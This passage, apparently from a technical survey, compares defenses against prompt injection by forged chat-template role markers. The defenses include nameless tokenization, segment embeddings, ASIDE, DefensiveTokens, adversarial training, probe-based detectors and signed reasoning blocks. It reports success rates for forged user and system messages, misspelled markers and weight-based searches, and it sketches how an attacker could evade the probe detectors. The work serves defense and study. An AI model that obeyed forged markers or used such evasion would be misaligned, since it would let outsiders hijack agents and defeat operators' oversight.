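These models are small or old, and newer ones may cope better with an unfamiliar format. Ye and colleagues found that the smaller gpt-oss model could still distinguish roles in a conversation after they removed every marker. However, a model that recognizes who wrote a message may still comply with a harmful one. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) searches for jailbreaks by automatically changing chat templates. An operator who changes a model's role markers would therefore need to repeat the safety tests in the new format,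 and with random markers those tests would have to cover many different strings.

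## Tests of defenses that assume the format is public

An operator can also leave the format public and limit what outsiders' text can do. Yang and colleagues do this with nameless tokenization, which keeps every reserved identifier in the model's vocabulary but removes the string that would let someone type it.

### How nameless tokenization works

Serving software normally inserts the messages into the chat template and then tokenizes the whole string at once. The combined string doesn't show whether a particular marker came from the template or a user. Nameless tokenization splits the work between two layers.

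The first layer runs the chat template with a placeholder in place of each message. Any marker in the result must come from the template, because the string contains no message text yet. The software cuts the string at these markers and writes their reserved identifiers directly into the token sequence. Everything between the cuts, including the role names and the messages, goes to a second encoder.

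Yang and colleagues make this encoder from the released tokenizer by emptying the table that maps marker strings to reserved identifiers and removing a step that adds sentence markers. The encoder still splits ordinary text as before, but no string produces a reserved identifier.

If a Qwen agent fetches a web page that contains Qwen's start marker, the copy on the page becomes six ordinary tokens, while the template's own start markers become token number 151644. The page's author can't make the page's text produce that token, even if they know its number, the marker string and the whole template.

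Yang and colleagues tested the guarantee on the 16,415 altered markers from their audit. With the usual protective setting, 5.1% of the markers still produced a reserved identifier overall, and 18.3% did on Qwen3.8-27B. With nameless tokenization, none did. Filters that looked for the marker strings also blocked every variant, but only nameless tokenization guarantees the same for untested strings.

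Nameless tokenization produced the same tokens as the standard method on every test prompt without an attack. Average accuracy on the three ordinary tasks was 88.9% with nameless tokenization and 89.1% with the standard method. The difference came from gpt-oss-20b, whose output varies slightly between runs.

### What filters do to legitimate text

Some text contains role markers for good reasons. A developer might ask a coding agent to repair a chat template, for example, and the agent can't do this if a filter has deleted the markers from the file.

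Yang and colleagues measured this drawback with 200 questions about short transcripts that contained the model's own markers. The model had to copy the transcript, name the first marker, count the markers, or replace each one with a given word. They compared nameless tokenization with three filters, one that deletes markers, one that masks them with a placeholder, and one that escapes them by substituting wider versions of the same characters. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over five models.

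| Defense | Copy | Name the first | Count | Replace | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 20.0% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| Deleting | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Masking | 0.0% | 9.2% | 32.8% | 50.0% | 23.0% |
| Escaping | 0.0% | 9.2% | 39.6% | 47.6% | 24.1% |
| Nameless tokenization | 74.0% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 41.6% | 59.9% |

Models did badly with no defense because a model copying a marker can write the identifier that ends its own message. Masking and escaping did slightly better than nameless tokenization on replacement, which does not require the marker's exact text. The transcripts were artificial, so the test measures how much filters damage text containing markers but not how often a real service receives such text.

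### What an attacker can still do

Nameless tokenization leaves the markers' characters in the message, and on most of these models much of a forged user message's effect comes from how the markers look. Deleting the markers therefore seems safer when the system message contains no warning. In that case, forged user messages succeeded 74.6% of the time after deletion and 92.8% with nameless tokenization.

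But an attacker who expects a filter can misspell the markers. The filters don't recognize the misspelled copies, which succeeded 93.0% of the time under every defense. For a fairer comparison, the table gives the success rate of the most successful attack on each model under each defense, with and without a warning that the user message is only data. The figures with the warning do not cover forged system messages.

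| Model | No warning: no defense | Deleting | Nameless | Warning: no defense | Deleting | Nameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.7% | 94.3% | 99.0% | 8.1% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 100.0% | 77.0% | 77.4% | 99.0% | 22.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 65.2% | 66.6% | 65.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

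By this measure, deletion is barely safer than nameless tokenization, and it damages legitimate text. Either defense helps a great deal on Llama and Ministral if the system message also contains the warning, but not much on Qwen3.8-27B or gpt-oss-20b, which often follow injected instructions that have no markers.

Another drawback of nameless tokenization is that forged system messages work better without real identifiers. Their average success rose from 46.9% to 68.0%. The rate rose on Llama, on Gemma (from 8.8% to 51.7%), and on Ministral (from 0.0% to 27.0%), but fell on Qwen3.8-27B (from 100.0% to 71.3%). Yang and colleagues point out that without real identifiers, the forged text stays inside the message that the model is answering. Average success also rose with the filters, to between 59.7% and 64.5%.

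This failure did not give the attacker a stronger attack in these tests, because misspelled user markers worked at least as well as the forged system message on all five models. It could matter more for requests that a model accepts only from its operator, but the tests did not include any.

On Ministral, masking the markers with a placeholder raised the success rate of a forged tool result from 0.0% to 76.7%.

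### Labeling every token with its source

Even with perfect tokenization, the model must infer from a few markers which text to obey. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, worried that this signal fades in long documents and that attackers can copy the markers, so they labeled every token in the model's input with its source.

A model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. Wu and colleagues add a second list that depends only on the role:

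x = e(token) + s(role)

The four roles are system text, user text, outside data and the model's own output. The model learns a list of numbers for each role during fine-tuning. If an embedding has 4,096 numbers, the method adds only 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 numbers to the billions already in the model. The application assigns the role according to where the text came from, so an outsider can't change it by writing something different.

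Wu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on ordinary instructions, then inserted a fake answer and a new instruction into its input data. This attack succeeded 92.8% of the time on a model that relied on special delimiter tokens and 59.6% on one with segment embeddings. Adding examples of injected instructions to the training data made both models completely resistant to this attack. On attacks that placed the injected text differently from the training examples, the average success rate was 17.1% with delimiters and 9.7% with segment embeddings. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers only limited robustness to adaptive attacks.

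Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of data instead of adding anything to them. They split each embedding into pairs of numbers and turn every pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

The rotated pair has the same length as the original and is at a right angle to it, since a × (−b) + b × a = 0. Each word therefore has two representations, one as an instruction and one as data, and the rotation adds no parameters to learn. An email program, for example, would rotate every token of an incoming email, and no marker the sender included could affect the rotation.

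Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. To measure how well the models separated instructions from data, they inserted an unrelated instruction into one or the other, and gave a high score to models that followed it only in the instructions. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over models with special delimiters. It also lowered the average attack success rate on two benchmarks of injected text, from 14.7% to 4.9% on one and from 45.6% to 28.1% on the other. It made no difference on a benchmark in which the user tries to make the model break its rules.

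To test whether the rotation itself was responsible, they also gave the injected words the unrotated embeddings and changed nothing else. The model then followed the injection almost twice as often.

The two papers disagree about segment embeddings. Zverev and colleagues found that segment embeddings outperformed special delimiters against injected text by at most one or two points on average. Their comparison models also had a prompt identifying which part of the input was data, and this may have narrowed the gap.

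### Separation combined with nameless tokenization

Yang and colleagues tested both methods against forged markers, using three released models from the same base model and fine-tuning run. One had no special separation, one had segment embeddings and one had ASIDE. Each cell below gives the figure for standard tokenization first, then the figure for nameless tokenization.

| | No separation | Segment embeddings | ASIDE |
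|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 86.1% / 86.1% | 85.1% / 85.5% | 74.7% / 74.7% |
| Plain injection | 7.4% / 7.4% | 15.5% / 15.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Misspelled markers | 74.0% / 74.0% | 5.4% / 5.4% | 0.3% / 0.3% |
| Forged user message | 61.1% / 60.8% | 26.0% / 2.0% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| Forged system message | 98.0% / 66.6% | 20.6% / 63.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

ASIDE stopped practically every attack, including those with real identifiers, so nameless tokenization could add nothing. But ASIDE was 11.4 points less accurate than the model with no separation. Zverev and colleagues had reported little or no loss for most of their models. They measured how often a model followed instructions and how often a judge preferred its answers, while Yang and colleagues scored short answers on sentiment, logical entailment and questions about a passage. The comparison included only one ASIDE model,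 so it is hard to say whether the loss is typical.

Segment embeddings lowered accuracy by only about one point and made misspelled markers much less effective. Adding nameless tokenization almost stopped forged user messages from working, but it tripled the success rate of forged system messages. Operators who combine two defenses therefore need to test the combination, even if each one works well alone.

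Both methods also need more testing on agents. Wu and colleagues and Zverev and colleagues used single-exchange conversations and models of at most 13 billion parameters. ASIDE has only two categories, instructions and data, but an agent's conversation also contains the model's reasoning and earlier answers, which are neither.

### When the attacker also has the weights

A defense can withstand someone who has read the template and still fail against someone who uses the weights to search for an attack. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker knows the user's instruction, the prompt format and every detail of the defense. Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged. It puts five new tokens before the prompt and trains their embeddings so that the model ignores injected instructions.

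With this defense, attacks written by hand succeeded an average of 0.24% of the time against four open-weight models on the largest benchmark, compared with more than 11% with other defenses that don't change the weights. Chen and colleagues then used the weights to search automatically for a string of tokens that would strengthen the injection. On a smaller benchmark, this attack succeeded 95.2% of the time without the defense and 48.8% with it.

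The results come from different benchmarks, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Hiding the chat template would do little to stop a search that uses the weights.

### Training a model on forged text

Developers can also train a model directly to resist forgeries. Edelman and colleagues found, first with small transformers and then with Qwen3.5-27B, that how well this works depends heavily on the choice of training examples.

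Training against misleading content had made the small transformers vulnerable to fake structure. To see why, Edelman and colleagues trained 64 copies from different starting points and examined which tokens the models used to identify the last message's sender. Before training on attacks, the models relied almost entirely on the words of the message. Afterward they relied on the latest role name at the start of a message, whether the marker before it was real or fake.

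In the "Who Said What" test, the two trained versions of Qwen3.5-27B also gained little protection against kinds of attack that were not in their training data. Training on misleading content barely helped against fake markers, and training on fake markers did not help against misleading content. But each version handled new attacks of the kind it was trained on perfectly, and both still answered every question correctly when there was no attack. The version trained on fake markers ignored copies of Qwen's own markers even though its training included only four other styles, so a developer may not need to anticipate every possible marker.

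Edelman and colleagues did not report a version trained on both kinds of attack. They think adding such examples might solve this problem in future models, but they consider the solution brittle because an attacker could find a kind of forgery that the developer left out of the training data. Their test used only yes-or-no questions, and a model that answers those correctly might still obey a forged request while working on a task.

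### Detecting forgeries inside the model

The serving software can always identify the true source of a message. If an operator could find out which source the model attributes the text to, any mismatch between that source and the true one would reveal a forgery.

Edelman and colleagues tested the simplest way to detect an attack, which is to have the user quote part of an earlier message and ask the model whether the user sent it. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B each wrongly attributed part of the tool output to someone else in all 1,000 attacked conversations, which exposed the attack. They made no such mistake in 1,000 clean conversations. But when the attacker added a sentence telling the model how to answer such questions, detection fell to 0% on Gemma and 25.0% on Qwen. Asking about every passage would also be slow.

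Linear probes avoid both problems, because they read the model's internal representation and don't depend on what it says. Ye and colleagues had trained role probes on single messages of web text. Edelman and colleagues instead trained theirs on whole conversations, with real role markers around messages made of random tokens. The words then gave no hint about the role, and the training data contained no attacks. For each token, the probe estimates whether it came from a tool. A tool result m gets the score

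S(m) = max P(not from a tool | hᵢ)

where hᵢ is the representation of token i and the maximum is over all tokens in the result. The detector raises an alarm if S(m) exceeds a threshold. An attacker can't lower the maximum by surrounding an injection with harmless text, as would be possible with an average. The drawback is that a single misjudged token in a long page is enough to cause a false alarm.

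In tests on the same two models, the probes caught more than 99% of the forgeries with no false alarms. Edelman and colleagues counted only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts. The probes also caught every attack that contained the misleading sentence about how to answer. They outperformed the best of more than 100 probes built in the style of Ye and colleagues, as well as probes trained directly on injection examples.

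Seeing no false alarms in the 2,156 clean test runs and conversations does not rule out a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, which would give that result 12% of the time. At that rate, and assuming that errors are independent, an agent that read 100 tool results during a task would raise at least one false alarm in about 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5% of tasks, which an operator who stopped the agent at each alarm would notice.

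Edelman and colleagues say that the detector can't catch an injection that doesn't impersonate anyone, such as a plain command that the model obeys even though it correctly classifies the command as web page text. The detector also treats user and assistant text as one category, so it would not flag forged reasoning that users put in their own messages.

The largest gap in the tests is that none of them used text designed to evade the probe. Anyone with an open-weight model could train a similar probe, because the method is public and the training text is random. They could then search for wording that fools the model but keeps the probe's score low. The sentence that defeated direct questioning was not designed to evade the probe, so its failure there is only weak evidence that the probe would withstand this attack. Nasr and colleagues broke several other detectors with adaptive attacks.

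### How companies protect reasoning sent back to a model

An agent's software may have to return a model's earlier reasoning after each tool call so that the model can continue from it. Whoever controls that software could edit the reasoning before returning it, which creates another opportunity for forgery. Companies with closed models have built checks against this into their interfaces.

Each block of Claude's reasoning comes with an encrypted copy, which Anthropic also uses as a signature to check that Claude produced the block. When the interface returns a block without its readable text, the server ignores anything a customer writes in the empty space. Customers also can't reorder consecutive reasoning blocks within the latest assistant message or drop some of them.

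On its newer models, Anthropic also ties each block to the system message, the list of tools and every earlier message. If a customer changes any of these, the block fails the check, so they can't attach genuine reasoning about one request to another. Anthropic introduced this restriction to prevent distillation, so the protection against forgery seems to be a side benefit.

Claude 4.6 and later models also reject requests in which the customer writes the beginning of Claude's next answer, a simpler way to pass off text as Claude's own. Anthropic allowed this on earlier models when reasoning was off.

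Google's *Thought signatures*, a documentation page for Gemini, describes a similar system. When a Gemini 3 model calls a function, the response includes an encrypted record of its reasoning, and the server rejects the next request if this record is missing. The page documents an exception for conversations that began on another company's model and so have no such record. A developer can tell the server to skip the check, though Google advises this only as a last resort because it makes the model perform worse. The application's developer controls this option, so someone who can only write a web page cannot use it.

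OpenAI's interface can also return encrypted reasoning. The developer reference page *websocket events* describes this as a way to continue a conversation that OpenAI is not storing.

### Proof of origin and secrecy

These systems encrypt the reasoning to keep people from reading it, and check its origin to keep them from substituting text that the model never wrote. An operator could use either protection without the other.

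A server can prove origin without hiding anything by computing a tag

t = F(k, r, c)

from a secret key k, the reasoning r and the preceding conversation c. When the reasoning comes back, the server computes the tag again and rejects the text if the two tags differ. Someone who knows the function F, the chat template and every word of the reasoning still can't make a valid tag for altered text without the key. A company that hosts gpt-oss could use such tags even though the model's format is public and its reasoning is readable, because the key belongs to the server. The company could also change the key without retraining the model, which makes it a key in the sense that Kerckhoffs intended.

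An attack can expose encrypted reasoning without defeating the proof of where it came from. The attacks Willison described recovered the style and content of hidden reasoning from encrypted blocks, but they did not by themselves enable anyone to create a valid block containing different reasoning.

Neither protection prevents an outsider from imitating reasoning in a user message or a document. The server checks signatures only on blocks submitted as the model's reasoning. If a web page contains text that sounds like reasoning, that text is correctly submitted as part of a tool result, so the server has no reason to reject it. The model may still treat the text as its own reasoning because of its style. Encryption can make the style harder to copy, but hiding the traces did not protect o4-mini.

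To stop this kind of imitation, the model itself would need to use the server's information about where each piece of text came from. Wu and colleagues' method already gives the model's output a different role from user text and outside data. It would label every token of a forged paragraph in a document as outside data, however closely the paragraph resembled the model's reasoning. But their experiments did not include forged reasoning, and a model could still learn to rely on the style and ignore the label.
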